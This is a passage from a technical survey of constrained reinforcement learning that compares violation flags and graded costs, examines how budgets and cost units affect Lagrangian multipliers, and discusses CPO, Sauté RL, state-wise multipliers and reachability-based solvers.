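A positive limit can also exclude every violation if the cost jumps at the boundary. Under a violation flag, an undiscounted episode total below 1 means the robot never broke the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) generalizes this to costs where every unsafe state exceeds some threshold and the future cost can't fall below a known minimum. A suitable limit on the cumulative cost expected from each state then keeps the system out of unsafe states. This is much stricter than a limit on the average over episodes, where clean episodes can offset bad ones. A hinge doesn't easily meet the threshold condition, because a barely unsafe state has a cost near zero.

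With a budget of zero, a Lagrangian solver's multiplier can never decrease, and sometimes no available policy meets the budget. Pan and colleagues required zero overloads and zero reserve shortfalls in their transmission task, and none of the four methods they compared achieved both. Even keeping all 54 generators running left an overloaded line on 3.5% of steps. When every candidate fails, a zero budget doesn't distinguish between them, so the engineer has to compare how often or how badly each one fails.

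### When a count is the wrong measure

For some rules, the amount matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The cost is the energy used on each step, and the budget is the energy in the battery. A flag for whether the car used energy on each step would only measure time spent driving, which is a poor guide to whether the car will arrive.

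For a resource such as battery charge, limiting the expected total may still be the wrong constraint. A car whose average consumption per trip equals its battery capacity could run out of charge on half of its trips. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter formulation that fits better, which requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1.

Severity also matters when power lines are overloaded. In Pan and colleagues' transmission task, the cost of an overload is the number of megawatts above a line's capacity. Training an agent with a Lagrangian version of PPO instead of ordinary PPO cut the share of steps with an overload from 35.5% to 5.9%, a factor of 6, and the average thermal cost per episode from 247.67 to 1.76, a factor of about 140. The Lagrangian agent still overloaded lines fairly often, but by far less. A grid operator worried about damaged equipment would want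 to know the thermal cost, which a binary flag can't measure.

A plain sum of excesses can also misrepresent severity. Suppose one driver exceeds the speed limit by 1 km/h for an hour and another exceeds it by 60 km/h for a minute. The first driver's total cost is 60 times the second's under a flag and equal to it under a hinge. Most people would say the second driver is much more dangerous, and a squared hinge gives that driver 60 times the first driver's cost.

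A positive budget on summed cost cannot express a rule about the worst moment. The rule "Never go more than 5 cm inside the limit" caps the hinge cost at 0.05 on every step, and Wachi and colleagues list such per-step constraints as a separate formulation. For a solver that only handles sums, the same rule can be written as a violation flag with a threshold of 0.25 m and a budget of zero. A second flag with a threshold of 0.3 m and a budget of 25 could then limit how often the robot makes shallow violations. With separate budgets for the two flags, nobody has to decide how many minor violations equal a serious one.

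A count of violating steps is the better measure when every violation is equally bad or when the threshold is a legal limit. It also makes sense when nobody knows how harm depends on how far the threshold is exceeded, because the user can at least understand a budget of "25 steps per episode" and object to it.

### How benchmarks set budgets for graded costs

Existing benchmarks give little guidance on choosing a budget for a graded cost. Tomilin and colleagues apply a single threshold of 25 to all eight CRAX tasks, although the costs take different forms. In the speed-limit task, the threshold allows 25 steps over the limit. In the height task, it caps the sum of hinge costs that grow as a humanoid robot rises above a set height. In the Goal task, the cost inside a round hazard is the depth divided by the radius, so the threshold allows 25 steps at a hazard's centre or 250 steps a tenth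 of the way from its edge to its centre.

The common threshold gives every algorithm the same target within a task, which is enough for comparing algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues also let users adjust it and test several values. But it doesn't make "safe" mean the same thing in different tasks. It also isn't equivalent to the 25 that Ji and colleagues use, if we read theirs as a number of unsafe steps. If hazards don't overlap, any policy that spends at most 25 steps inside them also meets the CRAX budget, but many policies that meet the CRAX budget spend far longer inside hazards.

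PowerZooJax keeps costs in separate channels and often sets their budgets to zero, which avoids having to decide how many megawatts or degrees are tolerable. The Lagrangian agents have a budget of zero in the transmission task and in a local voltage control task. All three costs in the data-centre task, including overheating, also have a threshold of zero. Pan and colleagues mostly report safety as the rate or number of violations, even where the underlying cost is a physical amount. The units still need checking, because "thermal" cost means megawatts of overload in the transmission task but the number of overloaded lines in a task with batteries and solar panels.

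A positive budget can be so large that it has no effect, and this may have happened in the benchmark's voltage task. The cost in that task is the number of points on the network whose voltage is outside the permitted range. Sauté PPO, an algorithm in which the agent observes its remaining budget, has a budget of 192 "violation-step-equivalents" for an episode of 48 steps. If one equivalent means one point out of range for one step, this budget allows four points to be out of range throughout the episode. With no control, the network averages only about 0.21 violations per step, or 10 per episode, so the budget would be 19 times the cost with no control and the constraint would have no effect. Sauté PPO's results were close to those of plain PPO, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it.

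An engineer can detect a budget like this before training by measuring the cost return of a few simple policies, such as doing nothing or heading straight for the goal. If all of them are well within budget, including any the user considers unsafe, the budget is too loose for that cost. This check matters most for generated graded costs, because a language model may choose a new scale each time it writes the function.

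## How Lagrangian methods respond to flags and graded costs

Two cost functions can make the same policies feasible and still train an agent differently, because a Lagrangian method estimates costs from a limited number of episodes and adjusts its penalty gradually. The size of the cost, how often it is above zero and how steeply it grows as a violation gets worse therefore all affect what the agent learns.

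### One training iteration

A Lagrangian method combines reward, cost and budget in one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The algorithm updates the policy to increase L and the multiplier λ to decrease it. An action that adds one unit of cost is worth taking only if it adds more than λ units of reward.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write out the full loop for their own variant of PPO. Without their additions, an iteration goes like this:

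1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The algorithm averages the episodes' total costs to estimate J_c.
3. It trains a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost from a given state, and a second critic that does the same for reward.
4. For each recorded action, it estimates how much more reward and how much more cost followed than the critics predicted. These differences are the advantages, A_r and A_c.
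5. It adjusts the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely.
6. It sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose the cost is a violation flag with a budget of 25, the agent averages 48 violating steps per episode, and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.23, so from the next iteration the penalty for each violating step is 0.23 higher. λ keeps rising until the average reaches 25, and it falls whenever the average drops below that.

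### A flat cost can still guide learning

Because a violation flag is constant inside the limit, it seems to give a robot there no direction to move in. That would be a serious problem if the algorithm had to differentiate the cost function. PPO does not. It uses a policy gradient, which, leaving out discounting, is

∇J_c = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A_c(s_t, a_t) ].

The derivative applies to the probability of the action, and the cost enters only as a number.

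Suppose a policy places the robot at a distance from the hazard that varies normally around some average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The expected value of the flag is the chance that the robot lands closer than 0.3 m, which is 98% if the average distance is 0.10 m, 50% at 0.30 m and 2% at 0.50 m. This chance changes smoothly with the average distance, so the algorithm can detect that moving outwards helps.

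If the variation is only 2 cm, a policy centred on 0.10 m will almost never land outside the limit. The flag is then 1 on almost every attempt, so it gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one action to another. A hinge cost still falls by 1 cm for every centimetre the robot moves outwards. A flag's flatness therefore matters when the agent explores too narrowly to reach the boundary.

Planning over several steps makes this less of a problem. A robot that is 20 cm past the limit and moves back at 1 cm per step has about 20 violating steps ahead of it, while a robot 10 cm past the limit has about 10. A critic trained on episodes in which the robot returns to the safe side will predict lower future cost nearer the limit, even though the flag is the same at both distances.

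SAC, another common algorithm, differentiates the critic's prediction, not the cost function. A critic trained on flags still has a slope, though it may be very steep at the boundary and unreliable elsewhere.

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a binary flag can be enough for a Lagrangian method. Its Lagrangian agents used estimates of the probability of a violation, in tasks where any violation ended the episode. With a simulated robot arm among obstacles, Lagrangian PPO violated the constraints less often than ordinary PPO and did the task about equally well. In a path-planning task for a vehicle that can't stop, Lagrangian SAC concentrated on avoiding violations and never learned to collect its targets. Ordinary SAC hardly learned that task either, so the binary cost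 probably wasn't the only cause. Theile and colleagues trained three agents per configuration and did not try a graded cost.

### When violations are rare

The rarity of violations is a bigger obstacle than the flatness of the flag. If one episode in 1,000 contains a violation and the algorithm collects 100 episodes per iteration, the chance that a batch contains no violation is 0.999^100, or about 90%. In those batches the estimate of J_c is zero, the cost critic trains only on zeros, and λ falls by η times the budget unless it is already at zero.

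If all the recorded costs are zero and the critic predicts zero, every cost advantage A_c is zero as well. The cost term then has no effect on the policy update, however high λ is, which is a bigger problem than the fall in λ.

Suppose each violating episode contains 200 violating steps and the budget is 0.1. The true cost return is 0.2, twice the budget, so λ should rise. But the estimate is 0 in nine batches out of ten and 2, twenty times the budget, in most of the others. λ therefore rises on average, but it falls by 0.1η in nine iterations out of ten and jumps by 1.9η in most of the rest.

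A cost that rises above zero before the violation helps with this, but a hinge cost doesn't, because it is zero in exactly the same batches as the flag. If the robot comes within 0.45 m of a hazard in one episode out of ten, only about one batch in 38,000 will contain no such approach. Both a widened flag and a proximity cost would record these near misses. For rare violations, then, adding a buffer before the violation matters more than grading the cost, although the buffer also penalizes permitted behaviour.

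The alternatives have limits too. A batch would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. An algorithm such as SAC stores old experience, so its critic can keep learning from past violations, but only if some have occurred. Redistributing the cost of a violation over the steps that led to it gives the critic more to learn from, but this also requires a violation to have occurred.

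### The effect of units

Suppose someone multiplies both the cost and the budget by k. The condition kJ_c ≤ kd is the same as J_c ≤ d, so the feasible policies and the best policy among them stay the same. Training does not. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← λ + ηk(J_c − d).

The policy update multiplies λ by the new cost, which is k times the old one. The effective price of one original unit of cost is therefore p = kλ, and it changes as follows:

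p ← p + ηk²(J_c − d).

At a fixed η, the penalty for a violation changes k² times as fast, because the measured excess is k times as large and λ multiplies a cost that is also k times as large.

Suppose a hinge cost measures depth in metres, with a budget of 1, a current cost return of 1.5 and η = 0.01. One iteration raises λ by 0.005, so the penalty for each metre of depth grows by 0.005. If the code measures depth in centimetres instead, the budget is 100 and the cost return is 150, so λ rises by 0.5 per centimetre, or 50 per metre, which is 10,000 times as much. The agent may ignore the hazard for most of its training if the code uses metres, but may become too cautious to move after one iteration if it uses centimetres.

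The penalties set by the starting value of λ and any upper limit on it also differ by a factor of k between the two versions. A limit of 10 allows a penalty of up to 10 reward units per metre in one version and 1,000 in the other.

Some implementations update λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This removes one factor of k, because the change in λ no longer depends much on the units. The other factor remains, so switching from metres to centimetres still makes the penalty grow about a hundred times faster.

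An engineer who writes one cost function by hand can tune η for it once. A language model that writes a new function for every rule may change the units each time, so training settings that work for one function may fail for the next.

This also complicates comparisons between flags and graded costs. If a policy's violations are always 0.10 m deep, its hinge cost is a tenth of its flag cost. With the budget scaled to match, the penalty on each violation (the multiplier times the cost) rises 100 times more slowly under the hinge. Anyone who compared the two without adjusting η might conclude that graded costs make agents less safe, when the difference came mostly from the smaller scale of the cost.

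### Normalising the cost

The simplest remedy is to divide both the cost and the budget by the same reference amount. If the reference is the budget, every constraint has a budget of 1 and the factor k cancels. The policy update has to use the normalised cost too, because if only the multiplier update is normalised, the effective penalty weight still changes k times as fast.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) adjust λ between episodes without changing the trained policy's network. They normalise both the excess cost and the predicted costs. They divide the excess cost by the largest budget in the environment's range and each predicted cost by the standard deviation of costs in the training data, so changing the units would leave both results the same. They set the step size as a multiple of the upper limit on λ, chose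 that multiple in one environment, and reused it in the other four. Normalisation reduced the tuning but did not eliminate it, because they still had to find a separate upper limit for each environment.

Dividing a rare flag by its standard deviation is risky. A flag that is 1 on one step in 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so each violation becomes a cost of about 32. If the data contain no violations, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails.

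Dividing by the budget fails when the budget is zero. CSPO's optional schedule sets the strength of its correction to the excess cost divided by the sum of the budget and a tiny constant, capped at 1. With a zero budget, almost any violation would reach the cap, so the correction would in effect be either off or at full strength.

A safer choice is the cost return of a fixed reference policy, such as an agent trained on reward alone, provided that this agent sometimes breaks the rule. The engineer can measure this return once and keep it constant during training. The division should also happen outside the generated function, so that a language model can't apply it twice or leave it out.

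Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, offer another way to make training insensitive to the relative sizes of reward and cost. Normalising the cost alone does not achieve this, because multiplying the reward by 10 also changes how high λ has to be.

### What the duality results promise

Theorists have shown that replacing a cost budget with a penalty weighted by λ loses nothing in principle. For any fixed λ, the highest achievable value of L is at least the reward of the best feasible policy, because a feasible policy stays within the budget, so the penalty term never reduces its L below its reward. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that reward.

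*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any blend of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. The problem is therefore a linear program in the frequencies, even though it is not convex in the policy.

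The proof does not require the cost to be continuous. A flag meets the first condition because it is never above 1, and the hinge cost meets it because the depth is never above 0.3 m. A penalty of 1/distance fails this condition because it grows without limit as the robot approaches the hazard's centre. A language model could easily write such a penalty, and the code should cap it.

The theorem doesn't give a way to find the solution. Paternain and colleagues point out that computing the bound for even one λ requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. They also show that a neural network policy loses little if it can imitate any policy closely enough. But if the network's action probabilities are off by ε, the visiting frequencies can be off by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99.

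A zero duality gap also doesn't guarantee that an agent trained at the right multiplier λ will satisfy the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the optimistic reading, in which constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning once you have the right λ. That reading can fail even in a very simple case.

Suppose a robot makes one decision, how far to cut into a hazard. It can choose any depth x from 0 to 0.3 m, and its reward is 10x, because a deeper cut is a shorter route. For each cost, the choice that maximizes reward minus λ times cost is:

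| Cost | Agent's choice as λ rises |
|---|---|
| Flag | 0.3 m until λ = 3, then 0 |
| Hinge, x | 0.3 m until λ = 10, then 0 |
| Squared hinge, x² | 0.3 m until λ ≈ 16.7, then 5/λ |

If the budget allows a violation in half of all episodes, the best policy under the flag is to cut in fully in half of them. No fixed λ reliably produces that policy. The agent always cuts in at λ = 2.9 and never does at 3.1, and at exactly 3 both choices are equally good. A solver that adjusts λ will tend to go back and forth across 3. The plain hinge has the same problem at λ = 10. The squared hinge avoids it, because with a budget of 0.01 the agent settles at a depth of 0.1 m at λ = 50.

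So a graded cost makes the agent respond gradually only if the cost curves upwards relative to the reward. If the last centimetres of the shortcut saved less time than the first, the plain hinge would also produce a gradual response, but the flag would still produce a sudden one.

Driving through a hazard takes many steps, so the total flag cost also rises with depth. Suppose the robot crosses a round hazard with a radius of 0.3 m in a straight line, moving 1 cm per step. If its deepest point is 1 cm inside the edge, the flag cost totals about 15 and the hinge cost about 0.10. At 10 cm, the totals are about 45 and 2.9. Going ten times deeper therefore roughly triples the flag cost but multiplies the hinge cost by about 28. Under the hinge, a rising λ pushes the robot towards shallower cuts. Under the flag, most of the cost comes with the first few centimetres, so a shallower cut saves relatively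 little, which makes staying out or going straight through more attractive.

### Why a zero budget is awkward

With a zero budget and no negative costs, the excess J_c − d is never negative, so step 6 can never lower λ. An untrained agent breaks the rule often, which pushes λ up, and λ stays high after the agent has learned to follow the rule. If a trained agent still averages one violating step per episode and η is 0.01, λ rises by another 10 every 1,000 iterations.

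Slater's condition also fails. No policy can have a cost return below zero, so none can satisfy the constraint strictly. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues and the analysis of CSPO both assume strict feasibility, so neither applies.

When the theorem doesn't apply, the gap may still be zero, but there may be no finite λ that gives the correct answer. In the one-decision example, a flag keeps the robot out of the hazard once λ passes 3, and a hinge does so once λ passes 10. With the squared hinge, the robot is still 5 mm inside when λ is 1,000. With this cost, the best achievable L is 25/λ, which approaches the correct value of zero but never reaches it. A solver with a cost budget of zero would therefore keep raising λ indefinitely.

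*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that shows the problem getting worse as the budget shrinks. Let σ be the amount by which some known safe policy stays under budget, and let Δ be the most reward that any policy could gain over it. The paper's strongest limit on violations holds only if λ can reach Δ/σ. If Δ is 20 and σ is 5 violating steps, λ needs to reach only 4. If Δ is still 20 but the budget is 0.1, σ can be at most 0.1, so λ must be able to reach at least 200. The paper's experiments cap λ at 10.

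A zero budget can work in practice, as it did for He and colleagues after they clipped their cost at zero. But a small positive budget lets λ decrease, and it restores Slater's condition if a violation-free policy exists.

### Late penalties and oscillation

Even with a sensible budget and scale, the multiplier λ tends to react late. Stooke and colleagues explain this by treating its update as a controller. Because λ adds up past excesses, it keeps rising while the cost is above budget and peaks just as the cost comes back within it. The high penalty then makes the agent too cautious, and as λ slowly falls, the agent starts breaking the rule again. In their task with a four-legged robot, cost and multiplier oscillated in this way throughout training.

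Their remedy adds a term for the current excess and another for its trend, as PID controllers in industrial machinery do. This greatly reduced the violations. The trend term should suit costs that change steadily from batch to batch. With a rare flag, the estimates might run 0, 0, 0, 2, and the trend term would react mostly to chance.

Researchers are still working on the same delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that an augmented Lagrangian makes λ steadier. Augmented Lagrangian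 methods typically penalize the square of the excess over budget. Like the multiplier update, this penalty depends on the units of cost, and doubling both the cost and the budget quadruples it.

Yu and colleagues observe that, for a fixed policy with average cost c and budget d, the multiplier's part of the objective is λ(d − c). The λ that minimizes it is zero when c is below d and the maximum allowed when c is above d. With a smoothing term, λ rises gradually instead of jumping, but the penalty still starts only after c exceeds d.

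Structural Dual Adaptation computes a new λ after each batch instead of adding to the old one. It uses two averages of the episodes' costs, the ordinary one and one that gives more weight to episodes with high reward. The penalty starts when the two averages add up to more than the budget. With a budget of 25, an ordinary average of 14 and a weighted average of 18, the sum is 32, so the penalty applies even though the policy is within budget. The reasoning seems to be that high-reward episodes indicate where the policy is heading. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start once that cost passed half the budget.

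On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, ordinary Lagrangian PPO exceeded the budget in 38.7% of updates and the new method in 6.7%, with almost the same final reward. A version that always started the penalty early, at half the budget, exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates, so starting early explains only part of the improvement. The new method also changed λ more than ten times as much per update, which suggests that the timing of the penalty matters more than its smoothness.

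The method has two weaknesses that matter for generated costs. First, in a batch without any cost, both averages are zero, so the method gives no early warning. Second, although it has no step size for λ, its smoothing setting β plays a similar role. While λ is below its cap, it equals β times the amount by which the two averages exceed the budget, so rescaling the cost by k again has the same effect as multiplying β by k². Yu and colleagues found little effect on final reward when they raised β from 0.1 upwards. They did not report results for smaller values, which correspond to switching from a flag to a hinge in metres.

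When the policy is over budget, CSPO adds a correction proportional to the excess divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. That length measures how strongly J_c responds to changes in the policy, so the correction is larger where the response is weak. The correction's effect on the policy doesn't depend on the cost's units. Multiplying the cost by k makes the excess k times as large and the squared length k² times as large, which leaves a factor of 1/k that cancels when the correction multiplies the cost. The ordinary λ inside CSPO still has the k² problem.

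On the Point robot's Goal task, CSPO earned a reward of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7, and Lagrangian PPO earned 21.78 at a cost of 22.0. The PID method earned only 6.36, so damping the multiplier does not guarantee a useful agent. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient estimates can become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous, as they are with a rare violation flag.

The test costs in these experiments probably include both flags and graded costs. Yu and colleagues used speed-limit tasks, where the costs appear to be flags. On one of them, ordinary SAC had an average cost of 981.93 with almost no variation between runs, just under the 1,000 that a flag would give if the agent were speeding on every step. They also used HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks, where average costs alone don't show whether the cost is a flag or graded. CSPO was tested on five speed-limit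 tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, whose documentation defines the hazard cost as a weighted hinge. CSPO did best on the navigation tasks, but this is weak evidence that it works better with graded costs, because these tasks differ from the speed-limit tasks in much more than the form of the cost.

How well a multiplier appears to work can also depend on whether one counts violations or measures their size. When Kwon and colleagues turned on their adaptive multiplier in a version of the Ant task, the share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the episodes that still went over budget exceeded it by more. An engineer who logged only one of these figures would have missed the conflict between them.

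## How other constrained solvers use the same cost

A Lagrangian method turns the cost into a penalty whose weight carries over from one iteration to the next. Other solvers use the cost to limit each policy update, track how much of the budget remains, set a separate penalty for each state, or find the highest cost at any future step. A cost function that works well with one solver can fail with another.

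### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, estimates two things from each batch of episodes: the cost return J_c, and a gradient b, which measures how J_c responds to changes in the policy network's parameters. It then looks for the parameter change x that raises the reward most while meeting two conditions:

(J_c − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

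The first condition requires the new policy to be within budget if J_c changes linearly. The second keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones, inside a "trust region", because the linear estimate is accurate only near the old policy. H measures how fast those probabilities change with the parameters. If no x meets both conditions, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as possible.

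CPO recomputes the weight on cost at every update instead of adding to an old multiplier, so it avoids the problem Lagrangian methods have with units. Multiplying the cost and the budget by k multiplies both J_c − d and b by k, which leaves the first condition unchanged, and k also cancels in the recovery step. Switching from metres to centimetres may still affect how well the cost critic trains, but it doesn't make the penalty grow thousands of times faster.

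The straight-line estimate works with a flag because, as in a policy gradient, it applies to the expected cost rather than the flag itself. If a policy places the robot 0.50 m from a hazard on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it breaks the 0.3 m rule on 2.3% of attempts. With δ = 0.01, one update can move the average by at most 1.4 cm. After a full step towards the hazard, the estimated violation rate is 3.0% and the true rate is 3.2%.

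The flag gives CPO no useful direction for reducing cost when it has the same value throughout a batch. If the batch contains no violations, the cost condition holds for every x and CPO optimizes only reward. As with a Lagrangian method, a buffer helps here and a hinge doesn't. If every recorded timestep is a violation, the policy is over budget and CPO takes a recovery step. A hinge cost still gives that step a direction, but the flag doesn't. The recovery step always extends to the edge of the trust region, however small the cost gradient b is, so when b is mostly sampling noise, CPO takes a full-sized step in a nearly random direction.

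CPO also comes with a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any single state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess can be as much as 1,400ε. The discounted cost from a binary flag cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. If the new policy adds a single violating step in just one state, ε is already near 1. If a cost function returns 10 for a collision and 0.1 for a near miss, the bound depends on the collisions, however rare they are, because ε is a maximum.

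In practice, CPO did better than this bound suggests. In the two tasks with the Point robot, Achiam and colleagues found that it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a method with a running multiplier often overshot or overcorrected. But Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) argue in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that errors from sampling and from CPO's approximations often push the policy over the limit, and that the recovery steps waste data and don't always work.

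FOCOPS, an alternative to CPO, multiplies the probability of each action under the current policy by a factor proportional to exp((A_r − λA_c)/τ), where A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages and τ controls how sharply the policy changes. It then fits the policy network to the result. This avoids CPO's linear approximations and inverting a very large matrix. But FOCOPS goes back to a running multiplier, which it adjusts by a step size times J_c − d, so rescaling the cost by k again makes the penalty change k² times as fast.

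### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent budget to what the agent observes. The extra number z starts at d and changes after each step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount on costs. While z is at least 0, the agent earns its usual reward. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the reward on every remaining step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task.

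With a violation flag, a budget of 25 and no discounting, z is the number of violations still permitted. After 10 violating steps it is 15, and the 26th makes it negative. The agent can take a shortcut through a hazard while z is high and avoid hazards when it is low. With discounting, z is no longer a simple count, because dividing by γ_c makes the unused budget grow. At γ_c = 0.99, an unused budget of 25 becomes 68 after 100 steps. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments.

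The budget also becomes much stricter than in methods that limit an average, because it applies to every episode. A robot can't offset one terrible episode with 39 clean ones. On a double pendulum task, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the average limit by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others, and their costs varied widely between episodes. The modified version of the same underlying algorithm did best overall. On a Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, it kept all but a few episodes within the limit, with somewhat lower average reward.

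Graded costs also fit this design. The pendulum swing-up test uses one that equals 1 at an unsafe angle of 25° and falls steadily to 0 at 50° on either side of that angle. With a hinge cost, z would be the total depth still available, in metres, and many shallow violations would barely change it. With a proximity cost, permitted steps near a hazard would use up the budget. Either cost may be acceptable if the engineer sets the budget for its unit. Sootla and colleagues also trained policies on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, which let them choose the budget after training. This could help with generated graded costs, since the right budget is often hard to guess beforehand.

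A signed margin breaks the method because safe steps refill the budget. The robot can then recover from a negative z and start earning reward again. The guarantee depends on the budget never rising, so Sootla and colleagues require costs of at least zero.

Three other limits apply to both flags and graded costs. Once the agent has used up the budget, the penalty is the same whether the robot leaves the hazard or stays in it, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage. The published code divides each cost by the budget, which fails when the budget is zero. Sootla and colleagues did not cover several constraints at once, although they note that each would add a number to the state.

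### A separate penalty for each state

With one multiplier, a unit of cost has the same weight everywhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this makes an agent too cautious in safe places and too reckless in dangerous ones. Its method, ALaM, trains a neural network to give a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. The network learns to match the target

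max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the discounted total of violation flags from state x onwards and ρ is a step size that grows when violations persist. The aim is for F(x) to be zero in every starting state, so that the robot never breaks the rule from there.

The resulting multipliers show how much a solver can learn from a flat cost. As the simulated robot speeds up, the multiplier falls inside obstacles, because the robot will leave them sooner, and rises around them, because the robot needs more room to brake. The cost critic learned this buffer from the robot's motion, although the cost itself doesn't include one. Unlike a fixed 0.45 m circle, the learned buffer depends on speed.

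Requiring a discounted cost F(x) of zero made agents too cautious, so the experiments allow values up to 0.1. A binary flag adds 1 for an immediate violation, which exceeds this tolerance. With γ = 0.99, a single certain violation is acceptable only if it is at least 230 steps ahead. If someone replaces the flag with a hinge cost in metres but keeps the tolerance at 0.1, a robot may stay 1 mm past the limit indefinitely, or go 10 cm past it on the next step. With a signed margin, later safe steps can cancel a violation, so an unsafe state can pass the test.

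The theory behind ALaM fits a hinge better than a flag. Its convergence proof assumes a deterministic policy and an F(x) that changes continuously. With a flag, F(x) jumps when a tiny policy change moves the robot's path across the line. The proof also assumes that F(x) is convex in the policy, which neither form guarantees. The practical algorithm uses a stochastic policy, which smooths the jumps, and it had the best overall balance of reward and cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The experiments did not compare flags with graded costs, so the choice here depends mainly on the tolerance, which favours the flag.

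### The worst moment ahead

F(x) combines the requirements for all future steps into one number per state. Yang (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most existing constraint formulations do something similar, and a sum is only one way to do it. Reachability methods, which come from control theory, take the maximum of the margin instead:

V(s) = max over t of h(s_t).

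*Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that V(s) is at most zero if and only if the robot keeps the rule at every future step. If V is computed for the safest possible policy, it divides states into feasible ones, from which the robot can still avoid a violation, and infeasible ones, from which it can't. A robot sliding towards a hazard too fast to stop is in an infeasible state even though it hasn't broken the rule yet. *Safe Score Matching* maximises reward in feasible states and minimises the worst future violation in infeasible ones.

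When a solver takes the maximum over steps, safe steps can't cancel a violation, so the signed margin is the natural input. Its negative values also measure how much room is left. A state with V = −0.50 has half a metre to spare and one with V = −0.02 has 2 cm, so a small error in a learned estimate matters only for the second. A hinge cost replaces both values with zero, which puts every safe state exactly on the threshold. An estimate that is 0.001 too high then makes a safe state look infeasible.

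The sign of the cost also needs checking. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which positive values are safe and the solver tracks the minimum. A language model asked for "a safety margin" could reasonably use either convention, and a solver built for the other one will treat hazards as safe.

To learn the values, a solver repeatedly applies an update called the feasible Bellman operator, which Xue and colleagues write as

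(B*Q)(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The inner minimum represents the robot acting as safely as possible from s′ onward. The maximum is the worse of the present margin and that future value, and the remaining weight, 1 − γ, goes to the present margin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns such values from recorded data and adds a worst-case disturbance at each step.

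Without the discount, the update might never converge to the right answer. If the current estimate is 100 everywhere and no margin is that high, the undiscounted update returns 100 everywhere again. With γ below 1, each update multiplies the error by at most γ, so every starting estimate leads to the same solution. That solution is no longer exactly the worst margin, but the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a good approximation.

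### What discounting does to a two-valued margin

The approximation matters most when h has only two values. This is the case in PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, which recodes a language model's 0/1 cost as a two-valued margin. Suppose the values are −1 for safe states and +1 for unsafe ones, and a violation is unavoidable in t steps. At the violation the value is 1. One step earlier, the operator gives −(1 − γ) + γ, or −1 + 2γ, and working backwards gives

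V = −1 + 2γ^t.

The solver turns the two-valued cost into a graded value, V, that measures time to violation. With γ = 0.99, V is 0.81 ten steps before the violation, 0.48 thirty steps before and 0.01 sixty-eight steps before. At sixty-nine steps, V falls just below zero, so the solver classifies the state as feasible even though the violation is certain.

Raising γ to 0.999 extends the warning to 692 steps. Recoding safe states with a margin of −0.1 instead of −1 extends it to 238 steps at γ = 0.99, but safe states then lie closer to the threshold, so small errors matter more. Leaving the cost as 0 and 1 removes the cut-off, since V is then γ^t, but it puts safe states exactly on the threshold, as the hinge does.

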